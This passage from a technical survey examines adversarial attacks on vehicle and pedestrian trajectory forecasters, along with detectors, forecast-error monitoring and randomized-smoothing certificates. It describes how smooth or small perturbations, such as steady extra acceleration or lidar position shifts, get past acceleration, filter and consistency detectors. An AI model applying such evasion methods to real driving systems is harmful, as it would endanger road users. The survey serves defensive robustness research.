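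| Contrastive encoder and SVM | Same kind as in the test | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| One-class SVM on the path | None | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Reconstruction | None | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.79 |

The acceleration cue is much less effective here than on Apolloscape, where the variance threshold's 88% detection rate and 27% false alarm rate imply a ROC AUC of about 0.8 or more. The sampling rate may explain part of the difference. Argoverse histories have ten positions a second, and at that rate even small tracking errors can make normal histories look as jerky as attacked ones. Jiao and colleagues also tested only an SVM on acceleration, and the SVM was the weaker of the two detectors in 2022.

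The contrastive detector is clearly better, but it would still raise far too many false alarms to be used for triggering braking. With the threshold set to catch 80% of the ADE attacks on Argoverse 1, its published score implies that 82% of its alarms were real. Attacks seem to have made up about a quarter of the test set, judging by the precision of detectors that did little better than guessing. If so, the contrastive detector wrongly flagged around 6% of normal histories. At that rate, in the earlier example, it would catch 80 attacks and flag about 60,000 normal histories.

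Jiao and colleagues also trained detectors on sideways attacks and tested them on ADE attacks. The contrastive detector's ROC AUC fell only from 0.93 to 0.89, but at 80% detection its false alarms rose from about 22 to 61 per 100 real alarms. The ROC AUC of a detector that used a compressed code fell from 0.86 to 0.58 without the traffic variables, but only from 0.85 to 0.81 with them. The reconstruction detector, which was trained without any attacks, also scored 0.81.

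The unseen attacks were fairly similar to the familiar ones, because the same search produced both with different goals. Jiao and colleagues also didn't test an attacker who computes gradients through the detector to try to fool both it and the forecaster.

### Smooth attacks and abrupt drivers

A smooth attack can get past both the variance threshold and the filter. If an attacker accelerates by an extra 2 m/s² throughout an Apolloscape history, the variance stays the same. Away from the ends of the history, the filter shifts every position by the same 17 cm and leaves the computed speed and acceleration unchanged. This fits Zhang and colleagues' finding that their defenses failed when a smooth path hid a real lane change.

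*SA-Attack* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2024) produces such paths in two steps. It first searches for a harmful shape without checking whether a car could drive it, then simulates a car that follows this shape with gradually changing curvature and rejoins the original route at the end. Across nuScenes and Apolloscape, the attack raised ADE by 120% and FDE by 82% on average, while acceleration never exceeded 1.8 m/s². About 10% of the paths from Zhang and colleagues' search needed more than 6 m/s², roughly the limit for an ordinary car.

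Yin and colleagues conclude that their attack is hard to detect, but they didn't run a detector. A low maximum acceleration doesn't guarantee a low variance, since a car that alternates between 1.8 and −1.8 m/s² has a variance of 3.24, higher than any of the earlier examples. Still, Yin and colleagues' results show that an attack can do considerable damage without violent changes of speed. *Realistic Adversarial Attacks for Robustness Evaluation of Trajectory Prediction Models* (Schumann et al., 2025) describes an attack that also keeps to traffic norms so that a detector can't trivially spot it.

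Small changes can also get past checks on how an object moves over time. *A First Physical-World Trajectory Prediction Attack via LiDAR-induced Deceptions in Autonomous Driving* (2024) describes a lidar attack that slightly shifts a car's measured position. PercepGuard, a detector that checks consistency over space and time, flagged only 4 of 400 attacked scenes. The proposed alternative checks key states against vehicle dynamics. This can catch a false measurement, since no car drove the measured path, but it can't catch an attacker who actually drives the altered path.

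Normal drivers can cause false alarms when they brake hard or change lanes abruptly. Zhang and colleagues attribute their high false-alarm rate to normal trajectories with the same acceleration pattern as attacks. *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Multi-Agent Trajectory Prediction via Transformer-Based Models* (2026) uses the trajectories of a car and up to six neighbors to find unusual scenes in NGSIM freeway data. The flagged scenes fall into groups such as unstable following, sudden braking and abrupt lane changes. None of these is an attack, and the planner needs an accurate forecast in all of them.

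Smoothing can make those forecasts worse. Suppose a car drives at 10 m/s and brakes at 6 m/s² for the last half second of its history. The speed computed from the last two positions is 8.5 m/s. The filter can't average the newest position, because the next one doesn't exist yet. If it leaves that position unchanged and smooths the one before it, the computed speed becomes 9 m/s, and a third of the slowdown disappears. The filter removes the same fraction when an attacker fakes this slowdown by shifting the newest position.

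### Monitoring forecasts over time

Some recent detectors wait to see whether the forecasts come true. *Building Real-time Awareness of Out-of-distribution in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) applies CUSUM, a standard method for detecting a change in a stream of measurements, to forecast errors. If $f$ is the probability density of normal errors and $g$ the density after a change, each new error $e_t$ updates a running score:

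$$S_t=\max\Big(0,\;S_{t-1}+\ln\frac{g(e_t)}{f(e_t)}\Big).$$

Errors that are more likely after a change than before it raise the score, and normal errors lower it. One odd forecast usually doesn't trigger an alarm, but a series of them can push the score over the threshold.

Normal errors also vary with the traffic. Guo and Su (2025), in *Adaptive Multi-Modal Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles*, found a low-error and a high-error mode in normal driving, with 6 to 42% of errors in the high mode depending on the forecaster and dataset. Their detector estimates the current mode and uses a separate threshold for each. On attacks made with Zhang and colleagues' method, its ROC AUC was 0.93 for GRIP++ and 0.95 for FQA, against 0.87 and 0.89 with a single mode. However, its precision averaged over detection levels was only about 0.11 for GRIP++ and 0.20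 for FQA, so most alarms were false.

Without information about what errors to expect after a change, the detector took 12.4 steps on average to raise an alarm, with a false-alarm rate of 0.035. By Guo and Su's definition, that rate means one false alarm about every 29 steps. At Apolloscape's two samples a second, the detector would need about six seconds to detect an attack and would raise a false alarm every 14 seconds.

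A newer version, *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees* (Guo and Su, 2026), uses pairs of consecutive errors, so it can also detect changes in how often the forecaster switches between modes. It compares blocks of 50 errors with those from normal driving and adds up the differences. Under the method's assumptions, raising the alarm threshold increases the guaranteed time between false alarms exponentially, but increases the upper bound on the detection delay only linearly.

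Guo and Su tested it on altered paths that stayed within 1 m of the original and raised ADE by 148% on average. With the threshold set to catch 95% of the altered cases, the false-positive rate was 24% on NGSIM, 31% on nuScenes and 39% on Apolloscape. The tests aren't directly comparable, but these results are no obvious improvement on the variance threshold from 2022, which caught 88% of attacks on Apolloscape with a false-positive rate of 27%.

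The movements of neighboring vehicles over time can also help reveal a suspicious history. *An Expert Ensemble for Detecting Anomalous Scenes, Interactions, and Behaviors* (2025) combines a model of how pairs of road users normally move relative to each other with a trajectory-prediction check on each road user's behavior. The ensemble uses video from the car and targets natural anomalies, so its results don't show whether it would detect an attack on a forecaster.

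Detectors that monitor forecast errors also have a delay, because the ADE of a six-second forecast is known only after six seconds. Zhang and colleagues' longest attacks lasted three seconds, so the planner could have reacted to the false forecast before the detector could compute a single complete error. Monitoring is better suited to lasting problems such as snow or a failing sensor, which Guo and Su also want to detect.

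## Certifying how far a forecast can move

Researchers have judged all the defenses so far by attacking them, so a better attack could still reveal larger errors. A certificate avoids this weakness because it covers every change within a stated limit, including changes that no attack has found. The certificates described here use randomized smoothing to bound how far a forecast can move.

### How noise leads to a guarantee

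Randomized smoothing first succeeded on image classifiers. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every input value, run the classifier on many noisy copies and return the most frequent label. Suppose 80% of the noisy copies of a photo get the label "cat" and the rest get "dog". An attacker who alters the photo shifts every noisy copy by the same amount. If the change is small compared with $\sigma$, the old and new distributions of noisy copies overlap heavily, so the share of "cat" labels can't fall very far.

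The lowest possible share follows from a worst-case argument. Let $\delta$ be the change and $r$ its L2 length. When the cloud moves, some inputs become more likely and others less likely, and how much depends only on their position along the direction of $\delta$. The share of "cat" falls the most if the classifier outputs "cat" exactly where the likelihood drops most, which is on the side that the cloud moves away from. The worst classifier therefore divides the inputs with a flat boundary at right angles to $\delta$. Along that direction the noise is an ordinary one-dimensional Gaussian, so a share $p$ before the change is still at least

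$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{r}{\sigma}\right)$$

afterwards. Here $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is its inverse. For $p=0.8$, $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is 0.84, so "cat" keeps its majority against every change shorter than $0.84\,\sigma$.

The argument assumes nothing about the network, so it works for any architecture and size. Cohen and colleagues also prove that nobody can certify a larger radius from the label shares alone. More noise allows a larger radius but makes the task harder. On ImageNet, a standard photo dataset, their smoothed classifiers' accuracy on unmodified images fell from 67% to 44% as $\sigma$ rose from 0.25 to 1.

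### Averaging the forecasts

In *Certified Human Trajectory Prediction*, Bahari, Saadatnejad and colleagues (2025) brought this method to pedestrian motion forecasting. A forecaster outputs coordinates in meters, so a majority vote can't combine its predictions. One alternative is mean smoothing, which averages each predicted coordinate over the noisy copies.

A certificate for the mean requires a lowest possible output $l$ and a highest possible output $u$. Without them, a few noisy copies with enormous outputs could move the average by any distance. Let $g(H)$ be the smoothed coordinate and $m=(g(H)-l)/(u-l)$ its position within the range, from 0 to 1. For every change $\delta$ with an L2 length of at most $R$,

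$$l+(u-l)\,\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(m)-\tfrac{R}{\sigma}\right)\le g(H+\delta)\le l+(u-l)\,\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(m)+\tfrac{R}{\sigma}\right).$$

This is the classifier's bound stretched to the range of the output, because the worst forecaster would output only $l$ or $u$.

Forecasters have no built-in output range, so Bahari and colleagues impose one using what they call adaptive clamping. They run the forecaster on every training history, record the smallest and largest value of each output coordinate, and clip all later forecasts to that range. The guarantee applies to the clipped forecaster, which will be wrong about a person who runs farther than the forecaster predicted for any training history.

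The bounds on the mean are also wide. If the range is −10 to 10 m, the average is 0, $R$ is 0.1 m and $\sigma$ is 0.2 m, the bounds are ±3.8 m. They would be the same even if all the noisy forecasts were within a few centimeters of each other, because the formula uses only their average and the range.

### Taking the median

*Detection as Regression* (Chiang, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) solved this problem for object detectors, which output the corners of boxes in an image. It replaced the mean with the median, which needs no bounds on the output because a few extreme values barely affect it.

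The bound follows from the classifier argument. Take one output coordinate, for example the final sideways position, and let $q$ be the value that a share $\Phi(R/\sigma)$ of the noisy forecasts fall below. Treat "below $q$" as a label. After any change of length $R$ or less, the share with this label is still at least

$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}\!\big(\Phi(R/\sigma)\big)-\frac{R}{\sigma}\right)=\Phi(0)=\frac12 .$$

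At least half of the forecasts remain below $q$, so their median can't be above it. The mirror image of the argument gives the lower bound. If $q_p(H)$ is the value that a share $p$ of the noisy forecasts fall below, then

$$q_{\Phi(-R/\sigma)}(H)\;\le\; q_{0.5}(H+\delta)\;\le\; q_{\Phi(R/\sigma)}(H).$$

With $R=0.1$ m and $\sigma=0.2$ m, $R/\sigma$ is 0.5. Since $\Phi(-0.5)=0.309$ and $\Phi(0.5)=0.691$, the bounds on the median are the 30.9th and 69.1st percentiles of the noisy forecasts. If these forecasts are normally distributed around 0 with a standard deviation of 1 m, the bounds are ±0.5 m, compared with ±3.8 m for the mean. Bahari and colleagues also found considerably smaller bounds with the median than with the mean in their tests, and used the median for all their main results.

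The calculation treats each coordinate at each time step separately, so the certificate is a series of boxes, one per future position. A drawback is that the median path may combine coordinates from the forecasts for different copies and turn in ways that no single forecast did.

A car on the road receives only the altered history, but the bound can be applied to that history because distance is symmetric. If the two histories are within $R$ of each other, the boxes computed from the altered one contain the smoothed forecast the car would have made without the attack.

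### The correction for a limited number of copies

The bound assumes exact percentiles, which would require infinitely many noisy copies. With 100 copies, the sample's 69.1st percentile is below the true one about half the time, and the upper bound is then too low.

Chiang and colleagues correct for this by choosing a more extreme value. Sort the 100 forecasts of a coordinate from lowest to highest. The $k$-th value is too low only if at least $k$ forecasts fall below the true percentile, and each forecast does so with probability 0.691. The $k$-th value is therefore a valid upper bound with probability

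$$\sum_{i=0}^{k-1}\binom{100}{i}\,0.691^{\,i}\;0.309^{\,100-i}.$$

For 99.9% confidence, $k$ must be 84, because the 83rd value reaches only 99.88%. By symmetry, the lower bound is the 17th value. If the noisy forecasts are normally distributed, the correction almost doubles the width of the box. A forecast of twelve positions has 24 coordinates, each with an upper and a lower bound. Using the 88th and 13th values gives at least 99.9% confidence in all 48 bounds together.

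The published algorithm doesn't make this correction. The code in the 2024 preprint by Bahari and colleagues takes the plain percentiles of 100 samples, and the pseudocode in the conference supplement to *Certified Human Trajectory Prediction* also applies the formula for exact percentiles without adjustment. The resulting boxes are estimates of the certified region, and some will be too small. Valid boxes from the same 100 samples would be noticeably larger.

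Bahari and colleagues criticize TrajPAC, an earlier verification method, because its guarantee is only probabilistic and its experiments often needed over 30,000 samples. But smoothing's guarantee is also only probabilistic, because nobody can compute the exact probabilities for a neural network. Cohen and colleagues call this smoothing's one major drawback.

The forecast is also an estimate, because the guarantee covers the true median but the car computes the median of 100 random copies. For normally distributed forecasts with a standard deviation of 1 m, the two medians typically differ by about 12 cm, a quarter of the distance from the median to the uncorrected bound. Using more copies reduces both this error and the correction to the bound. With 10,000 copies, the corrected upper bound is at about the 70.6th percentile instead of the 84th value out of 100.

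### What a radius of 10 cm covers

Bahari and colleagues set $R$ to 0.1 m in their main experiments. This L2 limit applies to the whole nine-position history, so an attacker can move one position by 10 cm or all nine by 3.3 cm each, since $\sqrt{9\times 0.033^2}$ is about 0.1. The guarantee doesn't apply if a lidar misplaces even one position by 20 cm.

The attacks in the adversarial training studies are much larger than the certified radius. Moving all nine positions by 1 m in both coordinates gives a perturbation with an L2 length of $\sqrt{18}=4.2$ m, 42 times the radius. If a car gradually drifts off its original path until it is 1 m away at the ninth position, the L2 length is about 1.8 m.

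Raising $R$ to cover such attacks isn't practical with 100 copies. The highest possible upper bound is the largest of the 100 forecasts, and it is valid with 99.9% confidence only if $R$ is at most $1.5\,\sigma$. At $\sigma=0.4$ m, the most noise Bahari and colleagues used, this limit is 0.6 m, or 20 cm at each of the nine positions. At that limit, the box would span the full range of the noisy forecasts.

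Changing the observed positions by even 10 cm can matter because forecasters extrapolate. Suppose a forecaster extends the last two positions $p_8$ and $p_9$ in a straight line for twelve steps. The final predicted position is $13p_9-12p_8$, so an attacker with an L2 limit of 0.1 m can move it by up to $0.1\sqrt{13^2+12^2}=1.77$ m.

Smoothing wouldn't help this forecaster. The noise is symmetric, so the median forecast is the same as the original. With $\sigma=0.2$ m, the final positions have a standard deviation of 3.54 m. Their 69.1st percentile is 1.77 m from the median, which is exactly as far as the attacker can move the forecast. Cohen and colleagues prove the same result for linear classifiers. Smoothing always gives a bound, but it reduces the effect of an attack only if the network responds to the noise less strongly than a straight-line extrapolation does, or if something removes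 part of the noise first.

### Certified errors for pedestrian forecasters

Bahari and colleagues used recordings of crowds from the ETH, UCY and WildTrack datasets, as prepared for the Trajnet++ benchmark. The forecasters receive nine positions and predict the next twelve, which cover 4.8 seconds. D-Pool, AutoBot and EqMotion are neural networks. The fourth forecaster, Social-Force, moves pedestrians by fixed rules of attraction and repulsion.

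Certified FDE is the distance from the true final position to the farthest point of the final box. If the boxes are valid, no change within the radius can make the smoothed forecaster's FDE larger than this. The certified collision rate is the share of scenes in which at least one neighbor is inside the boxes.

| Forecaster | Original FDE (m) | Smoothed FDE (m) | Certified FDE (m) | Smoothed collision rate | Certified collision rate |
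|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social-Force | 1.25 | 1.26 | 2.27 | 8.0% | 46% |
| D-Pool | 1.14 | 1.23 | 2.00 | 9.0% | 49% |
| AutoBot | 1.14 | 1.17 | 2.05 | 9.3% | 53% |
| EqMotion | 1.12 | 1.14 | 2.07 | 10.6% | 57% |

Smoothing reduced accuracy only slightly, but the certified errors are 1.6 to 1.8 times the ordinary ones. The collision column is more worrying for planning with these boxes. In about half of the scenes, another pedestrian is somewhere inside them, so a robot that avoided every box would often have nowhere to go in a crowd.

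EqMotion has the lowest ordinary error, and D-Pool has the lowest certified error. Bahari and colleagues conclude that the most accurate forecaster isn't necessarily the most robust. This is plausible, but D-Pool's advantage is only 7 cm, and its smoothed version lost more accuracy than the others did.

The supplement to *Certified Human Trajectory Prediction* compares the certificate with an attack on part of the data. PGD with an L2 limit of 0.1 m raised the original EqMotion's FDE from 1.12 to 1.73 m, while the certified FDE of smoothed EqMotion was 1.87 m. The original's true worst case is therefore at least 1.73 m, and the smoothed version's should be at most 1.87 m. Smoothing has the advantage of providing an upper bound, but these numbers don't establish that it reduced the damage, since the smoothed version's worst case could be anywhere below 1.87 m.

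### Noise level and denoising

Raising $\sigma$ shrinks the boxes because it brings the two percentiles closer to the median, but it also hides more of the pedestrian's real motion. With enough noise, the forecaster would produce the same forecast for everyone, with tiny boxes and large errors. The final bound half-diameter (FBD) measures box size as half the diagonal of the last box. For smoothed EqMotion, $\sigma=0.28$ m gave an FBD of 0.72 m.

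A denoiser improves this trade-off by cleaning each noisy copy before the forecaster receives it. The certificate remains valid because the denoiser and the forecaster together count as one function, and the argument works for any function. In the preprint, Bahari and colleagues used a Wiener filter, a classical method that removes noise based on its statistics. The conference version has a diffusion denoiser, a small network that learns from recorded paths to remove noise in steps:

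1. In training, add Gaussian noise to a recorded path over a random number of steps.
2. Train the network to predict the total noise added.
3. In use, work out which step has about as much noise as $\sigma$.
4. Start there, subtract the predicted noise for one step, and repeat until none is left.

The diffusion denoiser removes slightly more noise than the Wiener filter. With 0.40 m of input noise, 0.24 m remained after the diffusion denoiser, 0.26 m after the Wiener filter and 0.29 m after a moving average. The denoiser had a larger effect on the boxes. At an FDE of 1.2 m, it reduced the FBD of smoothed EqMotion from 1.20 m to 0.78 m.

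However, the preprint gives the same 0.78 m for the Wiener filter. Its errors for smoothed D-Pool, AutoBot and EqMotion also match those in the conference version, including EqMotion's FDE of 1.14 m and certified FDE of 2.07 m. Two different denoisers are unlikely to produce results identical to the centimeter, so Bahari and colleagues may not have rerun these experiments with the new denoiser.

They also tested the diffusion denoiser in a simulator where a robot crosses a crowd. The robot collided in 13.1% of runs with clean input and 21.0% with a noise level of 0.2. Adding the denoiser lowered the rate under noise to 15.1%. This result is useful for sensor noise, but it doesn't depend on the certificate.

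### Noise on every pedestrian, and run time

The results so far cover changes to only one pedestrian's history. That suits a single attacker, but sensor errors affect every track. When Bahari and colleagues added noise to everyone in the scene, EqMotion's FBD rose from 0.99 to 1.21 m at the same FDE of 1.13 m. They attribute the increase to interactions, because the forecast for one person also depends on the others' movements.

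The radius of 0.1 m also has to cover more positions if it applies to all the histories together, as it does in the theory. With ten pedestrians and nine positions each, an error of equal size at every position can be only about 1 cm per position.

Running the forecaster 100 times takes much less than 100 times as long, because a graphics processor can run the copies in parallel. On an NVIDIA RTX 3090, EqMotion took 0.07 seconds per forecast and its smoothed version took 0.1 seconds. A large forecaster that already uses the processor's full capacity on a single scene would slow down much more.

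### Certifying several possible futures

Many forecasters output $K$ paths, and a smoothed forecaster has to match them across the noisy copies. Chiang and colleagues had the same problem with object detectors, which return boxes in no fixed order. If box 3 is a dog in one noisy copy and a car in the next, the median of box 3 is meaningless, so they sorted the boxes and grouped them by label or location before taking medians.

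Bahari and colleagues instead assume that each output of the forecaster corresponds to one kind of behavior. This assumption is reasonable for a network with fixed outputs, where output 3 might always be the left turn. It doesn't work for a CVAE that draws new random samples each time, because its third path may go left in one copy and straight in the next.

The preprint and the conference version define the certificate differently. In the preprint, Bahari and colleagues took the predicted path closest to the true future from each noisy copy of the input, then computed the median and bounds of these paths. A car can't choose paths this way while driving because the true future hasn't happened yet, so the bounds only describe how the model scores on a test.

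In the conference version, Bahari and colleagues certify all $K$ paths and report the one with the lowest certified FDE. Choosing that path requires the true future, but a planner could compute all $K$ chains of boxes without it and know that each path stays inside its own boxes. For EqMotion with 20 paths, the reported FBD of 0.64 m describes only the path chosen with hindsight. The planner has to deal with all 20, and some of their boxes may be much larger.

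The reported errors are also hard to reconcile. The 20-path version has an FDE of 0.39 m and a certified FDE of 1.38 m. If all the figures described the same path and that path were centered in its boxes, the certified FDE could be at most 0.39 + 0.64 = 1.03 m. Either the path is off-center in its boxes or the FDE comes from a different path than the certificate. The second explanation is more likely because the preprint had the same FDE under its older rule.

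Boxes around the paths also leave out their probabilities. Suppose a forecaster gives "straight on" a probability of 0.9 and "turn left" 0.1, and an attack swaps these probabilities. Both paths can stay inside their boxes while the planner brakes for a turn that was unlikely before the attack.

### Smoothing as a defense without a certificate

In March 2026, Schumann and colleagues tested randomized smoothing on car trajectory prediction, using mean smoothing over 20 noisy copies of the input. They write that, to their knowledge, nobody had applied the method to trajectory prediction before, although Bahari and colleagues had already published such an application. They compute no bounds, leaving certified guarantees to future work, and measure only how much smoothing reduces the error under attack.

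They compare two kinds of noise. Position noise moves every recorded position independently. Control noise changes the acceleration and steering that produced the history and then recomputes the positions, so the noisy copies look more like real driving. For twelve positions a tenth of a second apart, their formula matches position noise of 0.25 m with acceleration noise of about 1 m/s². But that position noise gives the computed accelerations a standard deviation of about 61 m/s², a spread that won't appear in a forecaster's training data.

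The forecasters, datasets and drivable attacks are the same as in the earlier undefended tests, with attack limits of 0.25, 0.5 or 1 m. The rounD tests also include forecasters trained on noisy histories, with one new noisy copy of each example in every pass through the data. All smoothed versions below use a noise level of 0.25 m.

| Forecaster and data | Noise | Clean ADE (m) | Attacked, 0.25 m limit | Attacked, 1 m limit |
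|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectron++, L-GAP | None | 0.473 | 0.663 | 2.057 |
| Trajectron++, L-GAP | Position | 0.471 | 0.637 | 2.020 |
| Trajectron++, L-GAP | Control | 0.637 | 0.749 | 2.563 |
| ADAPT, L-GAP | None | 1.169 | 1.867 | 2.952 |
| ADAPT, L-GAP | Position | 1.420 | 1.617 | 2.723 |
| ADAPT, L-GAP | Control | 1.164 | 1.509 | 1.428 |
| Trajectron++, rounD | None | 0.116 | 4.989 | 6.335 |
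| Trajectron++, rounD | Position | 0.341 | 1.405 | 2.708 |
| Trajectron++, rounD | Control | 0.533 | 2.822 | 4.880 |
| Trajectron++, rounD | Control, also in training | 0.376 | 0.487 | 1.104 |
| ADAPT, rounD | None | 0.537 | 0.655 | 0.747 |
| ADAPT, rounD | Position | 1.504 | 1.582 | 1.644 |
| ADAPT, rounD | Control | 0.494 | 0.541 | 0.569 |
| ADAPT, rounD | Control, also in training | 0.647 | 0.669 | 0.685 |

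Schumann and colleagues found one setting for each forecaster that reduced the error under every attack on both datasets without retraining. The setting was position noise for Trajectron++ and control noise for ADAPT. The benefit varies widely, with position noise cutting Trajectron++'s error under attack by 57 to 72% on rounD but by only 1 to 4% on L-GAP.

A poorly chosen noise setting can increase a forecaster's error more than an attack does. Position noise almost tripled ADAPT's clean error on rounD. Control noise of 1 m raised the error of Trajectron++ under the weakest attack from 4.989 to 10.604 m. Schumann and colleagues chose the best settings on the same tests they report, so a developer with a new forecaster would have to repeat the search.

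They conclude that smoothing reduces accuracy on normal histories only slightly, if at all, but acknowledge that Trajectron++ on rounD is a clear exception. Its clean error rose from 0.116 to 0.341 m with position noise and more than tripled with training on control noise, which gave by far the best protection.

The attacked errors may be too low, because some of them fall as the attacker gets more freedom. With control noise, ADAPT's error on L-GAP was 1.509 m at the 0.25 m limit and 1.428 m at the 1 m limit. The larger limit allows every change the smaller one does, so the true worst-case error can't be lower. With position noise of 1 m, ADAPT's error was 6.576 m on unmodified histories and 5.716 m under the strongest attack, even though the attacker could have left the histories unmodified. The search therefore missed the worst change in at least these two cases. Schumann and colleagues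 call their attacks white-box but don't specify whether they computed the gradients through the smoothing.

Some of the improvement for Trajectron++ may also come from averaging rather than the noise. If two forecasts end 2 m to the left and 2 m to the right of the true position, their average error is 2 m, but their midpoint has no error. Trajectron++ draws its paths at random, so averaging over 20 copies pulls them toward the middle even without noise on the history. This lowers the average error when there is one likely future, but at a junction it can put the forecast between the two roads. Schumann and colleagues didn't test averaging 20 forecasts of the same unmodified history, which would separate the two effects.

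They say smoothing requires little computation but give no run times. Each forecast requires 20 runs of the network, a fifth as many as Bahari and colleagues used. Training on noisy histories takes about as much computation as normal training, since each example still appears once per pass through the data.

### How conformal prediction differs

Conformal prediction also surrounds a forecast with a guaranteed region, but its guarantee is about the true future. Developers measure the forecaster's errors on recorded scenes held out from training. Suppose they have 99 such scenes and the 90th smallest final error is 2.4 m. If the next scene comes from the same distribution, its true final position will be within 2.4 m of the forecast with at least 90% probability.

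An attack breaks that assumption because an attacker's histories don't come from the same distribution as the recorded scenes. Bahari and colleagues describe this dependence on the calibration data as a main difference from smoothing, whose bounds hold for any kind of change within the radius. The 90% is also an average over scenes, so the true position could be inside the region on nearly every straight road but outside it at many junctions. A smoothing bound instead applies to each history separately.

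However, the boxes from smoothing may not contain the true future. A forecaster that ignores the history and always predicts that a car will stop has boxes of zero size, since no change to the history can move its forecast, but it can be off by 60 m for a car driving at 10 m/s. *TrajRS* (2026) instead uses randomized smoothing to certify closeness to the correct future. Certified FDE also accounts for the true future, but only in tests, where the true future has been recorded.

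The two guarantees can be combined. Developers would calibrate the smoothed forecaster on unmodified scenes and find, as in the example, that the true position is within 2.4 m of the forecast 90% of the time. When the car later receives an altered history, its boxes contain the forecast it would have made from the unaltered history. If the car extends the final box by 2.4 m in every direction, the true position will be inside at least 90% of the time. The combined guarantee covers sensor errors of up to 10 cm in total, but not a driver who actually takes the altered path, because the calibration scenes don't cover the future that follows from that path.

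## Certifying that predictions stay near the true future

An output bound can be narrow even when the forecast inside it is badly wrong. *TrajRS*, published in June 2026, instead certifies that a pedestrian forecast stays within a chosen distance of the true future. *TrajPAC* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2023) had already checked a very similar property with a different method, and the two papers share four authors.

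### Two definitions of a safe forecast

Take a recorded scene with true future $F$ and a forecaster that draws several possible paths $Y_1,\dots,Y_k$ from the histories. Let $D$ be an error such as ADE and $s$ the largest error that counts as safe. *TrajRS* defines two properties:

- Robustness for the optimal prediction: after any allowed change to the histories, the best path is safe, so $\min_j D(Y_j,F)\le s$.
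- Robustness for all possible predictions: after any allowed change, every path that the forecaster could produce is safe.

Suppose a pedestrian turns left at a corner, and the forecaster predicts one path to the left with an ADE of 0.4 m and one straight on with an ADE of 3 m. With $s=2$ m, this forecast meets the first condition but not the second. Both paths are useful to a planner, so failing the second condition isn't necessarily a fault. The first condition ignores the paths' probabilities, which is the usual weakness of best-of-K scores.

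### From noisy runs to a radius

For each scene, the method works as follows:

1. Make $n$ copies of the scene and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every position of every pedestrian.
2. Run the forecaster on each copy and draw several paths.
3. Count the copies whose forecast is safe under the chosen definition.
4. Compute a lower confidence bound $\underline p$ on the true share of safe copies. At 99.9% confidence, the method overestimates this share in at most one case in a thousand.
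5. If $\underline p$ is above one half, certify the radius $R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\underline p)$.

The formula comes from the classifier argument, with "safe" and "unsafe" as the two labels. After any change of length $R$ or less, at least half of the copies are still safe.

For example, if $\sigma$ is 0.4 m and 9,000 of 10,000 copies are safe, then $\underline p$ is about 0.890, $\Phi^{-1}(\underline p)$ is 1.23, and the radius is 0.49 m. If only 6,000 are safe, $\underline p$ is 0.585 and the radius falls to 0.09 m.

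Checking all possible predictions takes a second round of sampling. The method draws 1,000 paths from each noisy copy and counts the copy as safe only if it can conclude, with 99.9% confidence, that at least 99% of the copy's possible paths are safe. This allows at most one unsafe path among the 1,000. "All possible predictions" therefore means nearly all of them. With 1,000 noisy copies, the test needs a million paths per scene.

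### Tests on pedestrian data

*TrajRS* tests Trajectron++, AgentFormer, the diffusion model MID, and MemoNet, which compares a past trajectory with stored ones. The data come from ETH/UCY and from the Stanford Drone Dataset, which gives positions in pixels of overhead video. Each forecaster receives eight positions 0.4 seconds apart and predicts the next twelve.

The main tests use the first definition with 20 paths, 10,000 noisy copies and 500 randomly chosen samples. The safety threshold is an ADE of 2 m on ETH/UCY and 50 pixels on the drone data. The table gives best-of-20 ADE on unmodified histories, in the same units. For the drone data, the noise levels in pixels are ten times the numbers in the headings.

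| Forecaster and data | Original | σ = 0.1 | σ = 0.4 | σ = 0.7 | σ = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectron++, ETH/UCY | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| AgentFormer, ETH/UCY | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.41 |
| MID, ETH/UCY | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.21 |
| MemoNet, ETH/UCY | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.39 | 0.54 | 0.59 |
| MID, drone data | 5.87 | 8.56 | 7.06 | 6.17 | 5.94 |
| MemoNet, drone data | 5.58 | 6.34 | 5.97 | 6.62 | 6.75 |

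*TrajRS*'s conclusion that smoothing doesn't severely reduce accuracy holds for Trajectron++, but MemoNet's error on ETH/UCY almost triples at the highest noise level. MID's error on the drone data rises by 46% at the lowest noise level and then falls as the noise grows, although one would expect error to grow with noise.

Noise also improves some forecasts, which is surprising because with $\sigma=1$ m the speed computed from two neighboring positions has a standard deviation of 3.5 m/s. The improvement probably comes from clustering. The method pools the paths from all noisy copies, sorts them into 20 clusters and keeps the most central path of each, called the medoid. The score counts only the medoid closest to the true future. *TrajRS* suggests that clustering reduces random deviations. But 20 medoids are also more spread out than 20 random draws, so one of them is more likely to be close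 to the true future. The original forecasters' scores don't include this advantage, and the table has no row for clustering without noise.

The main robustness score is the certified safety rate, the share of $M$ test scenes that are accurate without an attack and have a certified radius of at least $r$:

$$\text{CSR}(r)=\frac1M\sum_{i=1}^{M}\mathbf 1[R_i\ge r]\;\mathbf 1[D_i\le s].$$

Here $R_i$ is the radius for scene $i$, and $D_i$ is the smoothed forecaster's error on the unmodified scene. If 450 of 500 scenes have a safe forecast and 300 of those have a radius of at least 0.5 m, the rate at 0.5 m is 60%.

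*TrajRS* plots these rates as curves without listing their values. Each curve declines slowly as $r$ grows and then drops sharply. More noise moves the drop to a larger radius but slightly lowers the rate at small radii.

Up to the sharp drop, the original forecasters' safety rates under PGD were lower than the smoothed forecasters' certified rates. This is better evidence for smoothing than the comparison by Bahari and colleagues, which did not establish whether smoothing had reduced the damage. An attack gives an upper limit on the original's safety rate, while the certificate gives a lower limit on the smoothed version's. However, the criteria for safety differ, since the original must produce a safe forecast under attack, while the smoothed version needs only at least half of its noisy runs to be safe.

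### Why so many radii are 0.73 m

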